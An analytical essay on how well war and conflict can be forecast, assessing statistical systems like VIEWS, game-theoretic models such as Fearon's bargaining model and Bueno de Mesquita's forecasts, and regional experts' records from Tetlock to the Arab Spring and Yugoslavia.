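| 2018 | 0.1444 | 0.1443 | 0.1300 | 9.9% |
| 2019 | 0.1154 | 0.1068 | 0.1010 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1319 | 0.1230 | 0.1180 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9398 | 0.9279 | 0.9246 | 0.4% |
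| 2022 | 1.1375 | 1.1311 | 1.1274 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.2236 | 0.2234 | 0.2147 | 3.9% |

The gain nearly disappears in 2021 and 2022, the deadliest years. Across the six years, the correlation between the model's score and the number of deaths is 0.99998, so the score mainly measures how many people died in a year. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the small gains still matter. Fewer than 0.4% of cell-months in their training data had any deaths, which leaves little room for improvement in an average over all cells. In their simulations, differences of this size reflected considerably better forecasts. That may well be true for cells near existing fighting, but such gains don't help predict the sudden jumps that produced most of the error in 2021 and 2022.

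### Forecasts for 2026

Late in 2025, VIEWS published its forecasts of battle deaths for the following year. Ukraine came first, followed by Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria. PRIO compares the first three with the deaths that UCDP had recorded in 2025 up to that point:

| | Recorded in 2025 so far | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 59,600 | 28,300 |
| Palestine/Israel | 14,000 | 7,700 |
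| Sudan | 7,200 | 4,300 |

All three forecasts for a full year are well below the count for part of the previous year. For Palestine/Israel this is easy to defend, because the parties had agreed a ceasefire in Gaza in October. PRIO also says that the model allows for the possibility of the wars in Gaza and Ukraine ending in 2026. But if that were the only reason for the low Ukraine figure, the model would have to put the probability of the war stopping at the very start of the year above 50%. This seems too high for a war almost four years old. PRIO acknowledges that VIEWS's forecasts "tend to err on the conservative side".

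The forecast for Sudan had more than doubled within a month, which PRIO calls a warning of rapid deterioration. The increase was a useful update, but the deterioration had apparently already begun.

VIEWS ranks countries better than it predicts their death tolls. It identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven of the ten in 2024. Many of the deadliest wars last for years, so repeating the previous year's list would also get several right, and these results are hard to judge without the score of such a no-change baseline.

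The ranking also leaves out violence between gangs, because it covers only state-based conflict. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a newer model against VIEWS, reports 10,029 conflict deaths in Mexico between August 2024 and July 2025. That is more than twice VIEWS's 2026 forecast for Sudan, but Mexico is not among VIEWS's top ten.

### A forecast to 2050

Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, had earlier tried to forecast much further ahead. In *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (2013), he and four colleagues estimated how countries had moved between peace, minor conflict and major conflict from 1970 to 2009. They then simulated the next four decades, using projections of population, infant mortality and education. They predicted that the share of countries with an internal armed conflict would fall from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050.

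So far, conflict has increased, contrary to the forecast. UCDP counted 61 state-based conflicts in 36 countries in 2024, the highest number of conflicts since its records began in 1946. Those countries make up almost a fifth of the world's total, though a few of the conflicts were between states. The decline was forecast to be especially strong in Western Asia and North Africa, but Syria, Libya and Yemen soon had civil wars.

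The same model had done well in a test on past data. Estimated on data from 1970 to 2000, it correctly predicted 79% of the countries in conflict in 2007–2009 and raised false alarms for 8.5% of the others. If 15% of countries were in conflict, about 62% of its alarms would have been right, which is a strong result seven to nine years ahead. But a model can identify conflict-prone countries well and still be wrong about how much conflict there will be worldwide. Infant mortality and education change slowly and were expected to improve in most countries, which lowered the forecast. The model had no variable that could have captured a wave of uprisings like that of 2011.

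The decline may still happen by 2050, but Hegre and his colleagues' forecast is a reason not to put much weight on projections of a more peaceful world, even from a model that ranks countries well.

### Leakage in civil war prediction

Live tests take years, so most of the evidence for machine learning still comes from past data. Several papers using such data reported that machine learning predicted civil war far better than logistic regression, the method Fearon and Laitin had used. The best known was a 2016 article by David Muchlinski and colleagues, which compared the regression models with a random forest.

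Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, re-examined these claims in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). They found leakage in all four papers that claimed a large advantage for complex models. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than decades-old logistic regressions.

In three of the four papers, the leakage came from how Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing data. One of the three was their own paper, and the other two reused their dataset. Conflict data have many gaps, and researchers often fill them with estimates based on the other columns. This is legitimate if the estimates for the test cases don't use the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in the training and test data together.

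Suppose that most values for road density are missing, and that the known values average 30 in countries where a civil war began and 50 in the rest. A program that uses the outcome to fill the gaps may then enter 30 for the missing countries with a war and 50 for those without. A model can then "predict" the wars in the test data from the value 30, even if road density has nothing to do with war. In real data, the traces of the outcome are fainter and spread over many variables. A random forest detects them better than a logistic regression with a few variables, so leakage can make the more complex method look superior. In the fourth paper, some predictors were close proxies for the outcome.

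Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their civil war result concerned yearly data on the start of wars, which offer few cases to learn from, whereas VIEWS has millions of cell-months, so it doesn't show that machine learning is useless for forecasting conflict. But readers should be suspicious of a large gain on past data until someone has checked how the researchers prepared the data.

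Muchlinski later took part in VIEWS's competitions as a contestant, and Michael Colaresi, who had co-written one of the other affected papers, took part as an organiser. Contestants had to submit their forecasts for the live period before it began, which rules out this sort of error.

### Does theory help?

Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis (2020) argued that theory still improves forecasts. They used event data to predict the start of civil wars, with a small model based on research into how disputes between governments and their opponents escalate. Their model did better than models that used far more kinds of events without a theory to select them.

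Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward (2021) re-analysed the data and found the opposite. In their view, the result depended on how Blair and Sambanis had drawn the ROC curve, from which researchers calculate AUC. The curve normally rises in steps, one for each onset in the test, but Blair and Sambanis had replaced the steps with a smooth fitted curve. With the stepped curve, several of the models without theory did better than theirs. Blair and Sambanis replied that the smoothing was a minor technical choice, and that their model did as well as or better than the others on a range of measures.

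If the ranking of the models depends on how one draws the curve, the test probably had too few onsets to separate them. Beger and his colleagues seem right that the original claim was too strong. The stepped curve is standard, and a claim that theory helps should hold without smoothing.

Evidence from forecasts of violence in general, most of it continuing violence, favours models with little theory. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, which uses only the pattern of past violence in space and time. For all three of UCDP's types of violence, HydraNet had a higher average precision than VIEWS's 2020 model, which also used political and economic variables. Average precision summarizes how precise a model's alarms are at different levels of recall. Still, in the 2020–21 competition, one of the better models at predicting rises in violence took account of how peacekeepers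 affect a conflict, an idea from earlier research.

Theory also matters for acting on a forecast. The scoring committee for that competition, which included a former official of the German foreign ministry, pointed out that diplomats can do little about a country's history of violence, so a model that relies on it gives them few ideas for prevention.

### Continuing wars and new ones

These systems are good at finding places where violence is likely to continue. Mittermaier and colleagues note that their models, like others in the field, predict the location of deaths better than the timing. Poverty and weak institutions don't change enough from month to month to show when fighting will start, so the models depend heavily on recent violence. *The geometry of conflict* also uses the pattern of past deaths to forecast six months ahead, and suggests that 12 months is probably too long for reliable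 predictions of this kind.

Near an active war, the typical error is a false alarm. The models give a whole cluster of cells a raised risk, but people die in only some of them. An aid agency can tolerate this error when choosing a region for its warehouses, though less so when choosing a road.

The worse errors happen where there has been little recent fighting. In one grid cell in Cameroon, close to the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the values in Mittermaier and colleagues' forecast were zeros, and then a significant number of people died. In October 2020, Islamist militants from northern Mozambique attacked across the border in Tanzania, and most of the models in VIEWS's first competition missed it. Anyone following the insurgency knew it was close to the border, but Tanzania's own record of violence gave little indication of an attack.

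Sudden jumps in existing conflicts are also hard to forecast. Nine of the ten largest country-level errors of the "always zero" benchmark came from Ethiopia and Ukraine, and six of those nine occurred in 2022. A model could have ranked both countries as high-risk and still been wrong by tens of thousands of deaths.

An agency already working in Somalia or Sudan can therefore use these forecasts to plan next year's supplies, as long as it allows for a death toll much higher than the central estimate. A foreign ministry worried about a country at peace will usually get a very low probability of conflict, and current scoring rules give researchers little reason to make that number more accurate.

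## Game theory and formal models of war

Forecasting systems that learn from past violence rarely predict war in a country at peace. Forecasts based on a good theory of why peace breaks down might do better. Formal modellers try to develop such a theory by assuming what two sides want and know, then working out mathematically what they would do. Most use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Formal modellers have mainly offered explanations, but a few have also made forecasts.

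### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson modelled an arms race with a pair of equations. If x and y are the arms of two rival states, they change over time like this:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how much the cost of its own arms restrains it. The constants g and h represent grievances, which make a state arm even against an unarmed rival, or goodwill when they are negative.

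The race settles down if ab > kl, meaning that the burden of cost outweighs the states' reactions to each other. Suppose that k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and g and h are 10. Each state then levels off at 10 units of arms, because 10 − 20 + 10 = 0. If fear raises k and l to 3, kl is 9 and ab is only 4, so both states arm without limit. States this fearful can still disarm if there is enough goodwill. With g and h at −10 and equal arms of z, each side's arms change at a rate of z − 10, so the states will disarm if they start with 9 units each but race if they start with 11.

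Richardson compared the equations with military spending before 1914 by France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. When he plotted the growth of their combined spending against its size, the points fell almost on a straight line, as the equations imply if the two sides react alike. But he had only four points, and any steadily accelerating growth would look much the same. The equations also describe only arming, not the decision to attack. Richardson called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

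### Schelling's threats and Rapoport's objection

The economist Thomas Schelling studied rivals who think before they act. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a side can gain by limiting its own choices, which he called commitment. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so the enemy has to expect a fight. During the Cold War, the small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but its soldiers' deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

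Nuclear weapons make commitment harder, because few people believe a state would carry out a threat that would destroy it too. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two states dispute something worth 20 to each, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Neither would start that war on purpose. But one of them can put its forces on alert and send ships close to the other's, creating a 3% risk that events get out of hand. That risk gives the other state an average loss of 30, so it does better to back down and lose 20. The state that makes the threat runs the same risk, which makes the crisis a contest over who will tolerate more risk.

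Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who used game theory in his own research, objected in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists were hiding value judgments in what looked like technical analysis. In the example above, somebody had to decide that a nuclear war is exactly fifty times as bad as losing the dispute, and that each government should count only its own dead. Treating the crisis as a contest also plays down both sides' shared interest in surviving it.

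Critics who read a formal model can see its numbers and change them, which they cannot do with an adviser's intuition. But a minister who hears only the recommendation will not know that it depends on the figure of 1,000. The same problem arises when researchers score language models that play crisis games.

### Fearon's bargaining model

War destroys lives and property, so two sides would both do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement they would reach after fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them, and argued that most existing explanations did not address this question. The lack of a world government may permit war, and each side may expect to gain more than it loses, but neither explains why they don't make a deal.

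In his example, two states divide a prize worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning it all in a war, and fighting costs each of them 20. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30, to each. Any split that gives both sides more than 30, from 31–69 to 69–31, is better for both than fighting. In general, if p is state A's chance of winning, c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, and x is the share that A receives, both prefer a deal to war when:

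p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, whatever the balance of power. If A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, the range moves from 30–70 to 50–90. A stronger state can demand more, but its strength alone is no reason for war. If the chance of winning stays at 50% and the cost of fighting falls to 5 each, the room for a deal shrinks to 45–55.

Fearon assumed that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Something like a throne seems hard to divide, but states can often compensate each other or link one dispute to another. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that deals exist even when the prize is indivisible and that the difficulty is getting the sides to keep them.

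Private information can make both states so optimistic that no deal is better than war for both. If they are dividing 100 and war would cost each of them 20, two states that are both certain of victory each expect 80 from fighting, and no division gives both that much. The same problem arises whenever each state puts its own chance of winning above 70%, because each then expects more than 50 from a war.

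Rational leaders with the same evidence should agree on the odds of winning a war, so Fearon traced disagreements about those odds to secrets about weapons, plans or willingness to suffer. The two sides could avoid a damaging mistake by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength or to hide a plan that depends on surprise. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia meant the warning, but it would have given the same one if it had been bluffing. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

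Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put its chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the two estimates add up to 145%, enough to close the range in the example. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not have convinced the Russians without revealing how it planned to win.

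War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose that A's cost of fighting is still 20, but B's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, and only B knows it. A makes a demand, and B either accepts or fights. If A demands 50, B always accepts, and A gets 50. If A demands 65, B fights whenever its cost is below 15, which happens 30% of the time. A then averages 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 65, or 54.5, which is the highest average it can get from any demand. A rational A will therefore accept a 30% risk of war. B cannot reduce the risk just by announcing its cost, because it would claim a low cost even if its cost were high.

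**Commitment problems.** A deal that both sides prefer to war is no use if one of them will break it. Suppose that whichever state attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth 55 to each, and no split of 100 gives both that much. Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had caused many wars by itself, because even the great powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that this advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would keep and makes other problems worse.

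He considered preventive war more common. Suppose the prize is worth 100 every year and both sides discount the future by 10% a year, so the whole stream is worth 1,000. A's chance of winning a war will rise from 30% now to 60% next year. War costs each side 200. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 1,000 − 200, or 500. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year, A will offer only enough to stop B from fighting, which is 0.4 × 1,000 − 200, or 200. Discounted by a year, that is 180, so peace is worth at most 280 to B.

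B therefore attacks, although both sides would be better off if B kept 60 a year for good, worth 600 to B and 400 to A. A can't credibly promise to stay that generous once it is stronger. B fights because it expects bad terms if it stays at peace, and it may do so even if it doesn't fear an attack and neither side misunderstands the other. The rising state could avert the war by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, and Fearon thought that the great powers' old practice of compensating each other for territorial gains might have worked this way.

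### Can outsiders predict what the parties cannot?

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, drew a discouraging conclusion from Fearon's model. The error term in a regression is whatever the variables leave unexplained, and Gartzke argued that the outbreak of war belongs there. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational states fight only if at least one of them misjudges the least that the other will accept.
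2. Whatever they know about each other is already reflected in their offers, so it can't explain why an offer fails.
3. Rational states do not keep making the same mistake, so their misjudgements follow no pattern.
4. Outsiders know no more than the governments do, so they can't tell which crises will end in war.

Gartzke compares a government to an archer who allows for the wind. The archer's remaining misses are random, because he would have corrected for anything predictable. Gartzke accepts that outsiders can predict peace, because most pairs of states have no serious quarrel or no means of fighting.

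Commitment problems are the main difficulty for the claim that war requires a misjudgement. Gartzke sets them aside, arguing that a war over shifting power would have to continue until one side could no longer fight, and that this prospect would deter most states. Fearon, however, cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell attributes breakdowns in bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power, some of which outsiders can foresee, for example when a country is building a new weapon. Gartzke also notes that commitment problems seem more important in civil wars. Most of today's conflicts are within states, so his argument is weakest for the wars that forecasters most often have to predict.

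Known facts about power do drop out, as he says. In the example where B's cost is secret, raising A's chance of winning from 50% to 70% raises its best demand by 20 and leaves the risk of war at 30%. But known facts about cost do not drop out. Gartzke's proof used the same example and put the chance of war at 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, found a mistake in it. The proof had overlooked that A limits its demand because war would hurt A too. If C is the highest cost B might have, the correct chance of war when A's cost is 20 is:

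P(war) = 1/2 − 10/C

Gartzke assumed that C was at most 50, so the chance of war in his example is never above 30%. By the same method, with C at 50, a state that would lose only 5 by fighting runs a 45% risk of war, and one that would lose 40 runs a 10% risk. An outsider who could tell these states apart could make useful forecasts, though not confident ones. If the two kinds of crisis were equally common, knowing the exact risks would improve the Brier score from 0.199 to 0.169, about 15%. Coletta and Gartzke, however, doubted that anyone could measure such costs well enough to know how many crises should end in war if the model is right.

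The claim that mistakes follow no pattern assumes that leaders are rational. If leaders usually overrate their own armies, an outsider who knows this could make better predictions than they do. Gartzke concedes this but says the explanation is then no longer rationalist. Knowing about the bias may not help much in practice, because outsiders can share it. In 1904 most European observers also expected Russia to beat Japan. The main exception was the British, who knew Japan's forces better because they were its allies.

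An outside academic usually knows less than the parties, but an outside government with spies in both capitals may not. For weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States warned publicly that an invasion might be imminent. Gartzke allows for predictions based on secret information of this kind.

His conclusion fits part of the forecasting record, since statistical models are better at ruling out wars than at predicting the next one. That doesn't confirm his explanation, because rare events and poor data would produce the same record. Successful forecasts of continuing violence don't count against his argument either, because it is about how wars start.

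### Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has long used game theory to forecast political decisions, including for the CIA. His model needs three estimates for each player: the position it wants on a scale, its influence, and the salience of the issue, meaning how much the player cares about it. These made-up numbers describe a dispute over how much autonomy to give a rebel region, from 0 for none to 100 for independence:

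| Player | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 0 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| President | 20 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Foreign donors | 60 | 70 | 40% | 28 |
| Rebels | 100 | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The first forecast is the weighted median, the position at which the running sum of the weights reaches half the total. The total here is 190, and the running sum passes 95 at the president's position of 20, so that is the forecast. The older version of the model then simulates rounds of bargaining. Players challenge one another when they expect to gain, and those who expect to lose a challenge move towards the challenger. The program recalculates the median until the positions settle.

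The estimates usually come from regional experts, and a single estimate can change the forecast. If the expert puts the army's salience at 40% instead of 90%, its weight falls to 32 and the first forecast jumps from 20 to 60.

The most famous evidence for the model comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying that the agency tested it on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it "accurate 90 percent of the time". The accompanying text describes a "forecasting face-off" with the CIA's own analysts, which suggests that the model won. But in a declassified article from the agency's internal journal, Feder reported that traditional analysis was also right about 90% of the time. He thought the model's advantage was precision, because it hit the "bull's eye" twice as often. That may be valuable to a policymaker, but it is a much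 smaller advantage than a reader would infer from the 90% figure alone.

Even 90% is hard to interpret without the score of a baseline that always predicts no change, which would also be high if governments seldom changed their policy. Carnegie Council's *The Predictioneers Game* credits Bueno de Mesquita with predicting Brezhnev's successor, the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, the Tiananmen Square massacre and the Gulf War, but a list of successes doesn't show how often he was wrong. Outsiders could not check by running the commercial program because he kept its code private.

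Bueno de Mesquita later published a more open test, *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), which compared a new version of his model with several rival models on European Union decisions. The new version did better in most of the comparisons. Including rival models makes this better evidence, but bargaining over European legislation has fixed procedures and no risk of war, so success there may not carry over to a military crisis.

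### Game theorists against students

In a 1962 review of laboratory experiments, Rapoport and Carol Orwant concluded that game theory "is not descriptive and will not predict human behavior". Forty years later, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green found no study comparing game theorists' forecasts of real conflicts with other people's, so he conducted one.

For a study reported in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 took part. They read descriptions of six past conflicts, most of them disguised, and chose the most likely decision from a list. Other people, mostly students, did the same using only their judgement. A third set of participants, also mostly students, role-played the conflicts in groups, and each group's decision counted as its forecast. The game theorists were right 37% of the time, the unaided judges 28% and the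 role-players 64%, compared with 27% expected from guessing.

Some commentators suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green therefore added three of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to predict, and dropped one of the original six. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight:

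| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers' dispute over a steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
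| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better on average than the unaided judges, and the more experienced game theorists were no more accurate than the rest. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflict to guess how accurate each group had been, their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-players and 30% for unaided judges.

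The tie depends partly on the dropped case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. Green left it out because the consumers on the other side took no part in the decision. That is a reasonable rule for a study of interaction, but he adopted it after the results were in, and this was the game theorists' best case by far. They were right 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the role-players. With the case restored, game theorists average about 37% accuracy, slightly ahead of unaided judges at about 31% but far behind role-players at about 63%.

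Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the original design had favoured the game theorists, so the true advantage of role-playing was probably larger. He was not a neutral critic, since he and his colleagues had collected the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts.

A more serious problem is that the game theorists do not seem to have used much game theory. Green found no evidence that any of them built a formal model. In the first study, they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, including reading time. Five economics students rated their explanations for signs of game theory, giving an average of 2.2 out of 10. The experiments show that game theorists' quick opinions are of little use, but they do not test how well a carefully built model would do.

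The case for role-playing is stronger. The role-players beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, and their most common forecast was right in seven, compared with three for the game theorists. Schelling had suggested a reason in 1961, when he wrote that acting out a crisis brings up complications that no straightforward analysis would. But in six of the eight conflicts, someone had drawn up the list of possible decisions after the outcome was known, which gave the participants help that a real forecaster would lack.

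Only the Euphrates dispute was between states. Syria had dammed the river, both countries had troops on the border, and Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam. Six of the eight game theorists and nine of the ten role-playing groups correctly predicted that Syria would release more water. These samples are too small to show that role-playing was better here. Anyone who assumed that most crises end without a war would also have been right, so the dispute does not test whether role-players can predict a war.

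## Regional experts and case studies

A specialist on Sudan who calls a coup "a real possibility" cannot be proved wrong. To judge area studies by the same standard as a statistical model, researchers must ask specialists for probabilities and compare them with what happens. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for almost twenty years.

### Tetlock's experts

WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* reports that the study had collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts in politics, universities, business and journalism by the time it ended in 2003. A typical question had three possible answers, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. The experts gave each answer a probability, with the three adding up to 100%. They answered questions about their own specialty and about other fields.

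Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert scored slightly worse than someone who gave all three answers an equal chance, like a chimpanzee throwing darts. Even knowledgeable people can score this badly if they are overconfident. With three outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. Equal chances always score (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67. An expert who gives 80% to a favourite and 10% to each alternative scores 0.06 when the favourite comes true and 1.46 when it does not. If the favourites come true half the time, the expert averages 0.76, which is worse than equal chances even though a random guess is right only a third of the time. Giving 50% to the favourite and 25% to each alternative would have improved the expert's average to 0.63, which is better than equal chances.

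The experts did even worse when compared with simple rules. By Tetlock's measure, the best human forecasters could predict about 20% of the variation in outcomes. Rules that extended each country's recent trend predicted 25% to 30%, and formal time-series models averaged 47%. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, objects to the usual summary that experts are terrible forecasters, because other people are worse. Students who had short briefings from Tetlock did far worse than the professionals.

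Specialists did not forecast events in their own region significantly better than experts from other fields did. This is the study's most important result for area studies. The "non-specialists" were mostly other professionals who followed world affairs, so the study shows that knowledge beyond that level added little to forecasts of this kind. It doesn't show that informed outsiders could do without the specialists whose articles they read.

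Good forecasters differed from bad ones in how they thought. In the terms Tetlock borrowed from Isaiah Berlin, hedgehogs explain everything with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and change their minds more easily. CXO Advisory's summary of the book reports that foxes did better in both short-term and long-term forecasts, though even they did much worse than the statistical models. Hedgehogs did especially poorly when forecasting the distant future in their own specialty, perhaps because knowing more made it easier to find facts that supported their theories. Extra knowledge may have helped foxes a little and seems to have hurt hedgehogs, so the average for specialists combines both effects.

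Tetlock's questions also needed answers that anyone could look up. He didn't ask the specialists what a slogan meant to the crowd that chanted it, or which of two ministers the army would obey. The study is strong evidence against trusting a specialist's confident prediction about a country's next five years, but it hardly tests what specialists spend most of their time finding out.

### Iran, the Soviet Union and the Arab uprisings

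Anyone who knew Iran's fortieth-day mourning custom could have predicted when the next round of protests would come in the spring of 1978, but it was harder to foresee where the protests would lead. In August the CIA wrote that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". In late September the Pentagon's intelligence agency expected the shah to stay in power for another ten years, but he left the country on 16 January 1979.

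The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed this failure for the CIA, found that the analysts had relied on a belief that events could hardly disprove. They thought the shah would crack down with full force if his rule were in real danger, which was reasonable given how he had ruled until then. So when he held back, they took this evidence of his weakness as a sign that he was confident and the danger was not serious.

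The Soviet case is less clear-cut. Most Western scholars of the Soviet Union did not expect it to break up, but declassified papers from 1989–91, published by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, show government analysts describing a deepening crisis. In April 1991, the CIA paper *The Soviet Cauldron* warned that hardliners were preparing to use force, and they attempted a coup that August. The analysts were reading signs already visible by April, so the paper was a good warning of a coup rather than an early forecast of the collapse.

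One regional specialist who did expect the Soviet Union to break up got the mechanism wrong. In 1978 the French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse argued that the fast-growing Muslim population of Central Asia would strain the union. But in March 1991 the Central Asian republics voted by more than 90% to keep it. The Baltic states, the Caucasus, Ukraine and Russia itself broke it up, so a government that had acted on her forecast would have focused its diplomacy on the wrong republics.

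Most Middle East specialists also failed to foresee the Arab Spring of 2011. F. Gregory Gause, who studies Arab politics, published a well-known self-criticism in *Foreign Affairs*. In its opening, reproduced in Middle East Forum's *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring*, he writes that the vast majority of academic specialists were as surprised as everyone else. They knew that the regimes were unpopular and had serious economic problems, but they had focused on explaining why such regimes lasted, and had become good at it.

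*Did Middle East Studies Miss the Arab Spring?* (2011) lists the three things Gause thought Middle East scholars had underrated: relations between rulers and their armies, the state's role in the economy, and the shared Arab identity that helped protest spread. The armies made the clearest difference. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies let their presidents fall, Libya's split, and most of Syria's stayed loyal. Scholars had paid little attention to officers since the coups of the 1950s and 1960s died down.

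Some colleagues thought Gause had been too hard on them. Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab Uprisings* replies that popular mobilisation had been a major subject in the field, and that few graduate students could have avoided it. This is a fair defence of what the field taught, but studying how people mobilise is different from predicting that they will do so soon. *Unrest in the Arab World* makes a better argument. It admits that nobody predicted the uprisings, but points out that many scholars expected the removal of the leaders of Syria and Libya to be much less smooth than in Tunisia and Egypt. Scholars had also warned policymakers that dismantling the Iraqi state would leave a security vacuum lasting years. These are conditional forecasts, about what will follow if something else happens first. They are hard to score with Tetlock's method because the condition often never occurs,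 but they are closer to what an adviser needs.

*Explaining the Unexpected* compares the surprises of 1989 in Eastern Europe and 2011 in the Arab world, and finds that political scientists were caught off guard for the same reason both times. They had studied each region mainly by asking why it had not become more like Western Europe and the United States. That would explain why they watched for elections and reforms and gave less thought to mass protests.

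### Why insiders are surprised too

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) offers an explanation that does not blame the experts. He observes that people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. A government that seems unshakeable can therefore lose its support after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

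Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1991, with an example that shows how little it can take. In a society of ten people, each person will protest once a certain percentage of the population is already protesting. Their thresholds are:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The first person always protests, which makes 10%. The second will join only at 20%, so the protest stays at one person. If a bad encounter with the police lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%, that person joins, the total reaches 20%, the third person joins, and the protest grows until nine of the ten are protesting. If the third person's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, the same encounter would have produced two protesters and no revolution. Before the encounter, an observer would have seen one protester in either case.

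Ordinary expertise can't overcome this, because the thresholds are private and people may not know their own. When pollsters asked East Germans in 1990 whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise and only 5% said they had expected it. The share who had expected it was probably even lower, since people tend to misremember having foreseen events.

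The theory's weakness is that it is hard to refute, because it fits a quiet country as well as a revolution. It also leaves regional specialists with more to do than it first suggests. Lisa Wedeen, who did fieldwork in Syria in the 1990s, showed that Syrians joined in the cult of President Hafez al-Assad without believing it. A specialist who learns this from jokes and private conversations can warn a government not to rely on public loyalty, but still cannot say when a revolution will come. Kuran's argument also concerns revolutions, which need thousands of people to act, so it explains little about a war that one leader orders.

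### Yugoslavia, 1990

The best-known success is the National Foreign Intelligence Board's *Yugoslavia Transformed*, a US intelligence estimate issued on 18 October 1990. It predicted that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within one year and probably dissolve within two. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence eight months later.

*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015), a study for the CIA, checked the rest of the estimate against events. The estimate correctly predicted that Serbia would block a looser confederation, that this would push Slovenia and Croatia towards leaving, and that Serbia would stir up Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia to gain territory. It wrongly predicted heavy fighting in Kosovo soon, and it underestimated how fast civil war would come. It also contained little about Bosnia, where the worst of the war took place.

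Treverton and Miles leave out another forecast of doubtful accuracy. The U.S. State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992* quotes the estimate's prediction that "a full-scale interrepublic war is unlikely", although serious violence between communities would follow the breakup. Within a year the Serb-dominated federal army was besieging Croatian cities. It is debatable whether that was a war between republics, but a reader of the estimate would have prepared more for riots and massacres than for artillery.

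The estimate's first draft concluded that the Yugoslavs would "muddle through", because the alternative was too dark for them to allow. Marten van Heuven, the officer in charge, had visited Belgrade while it was being written and no longer believed this, so he gave the job to another drafter. His visit evidently helped. But an officer who replaces a draft because he disagrees with it will also do so when he is wrong, and studies of successful foresight leave those cases out.

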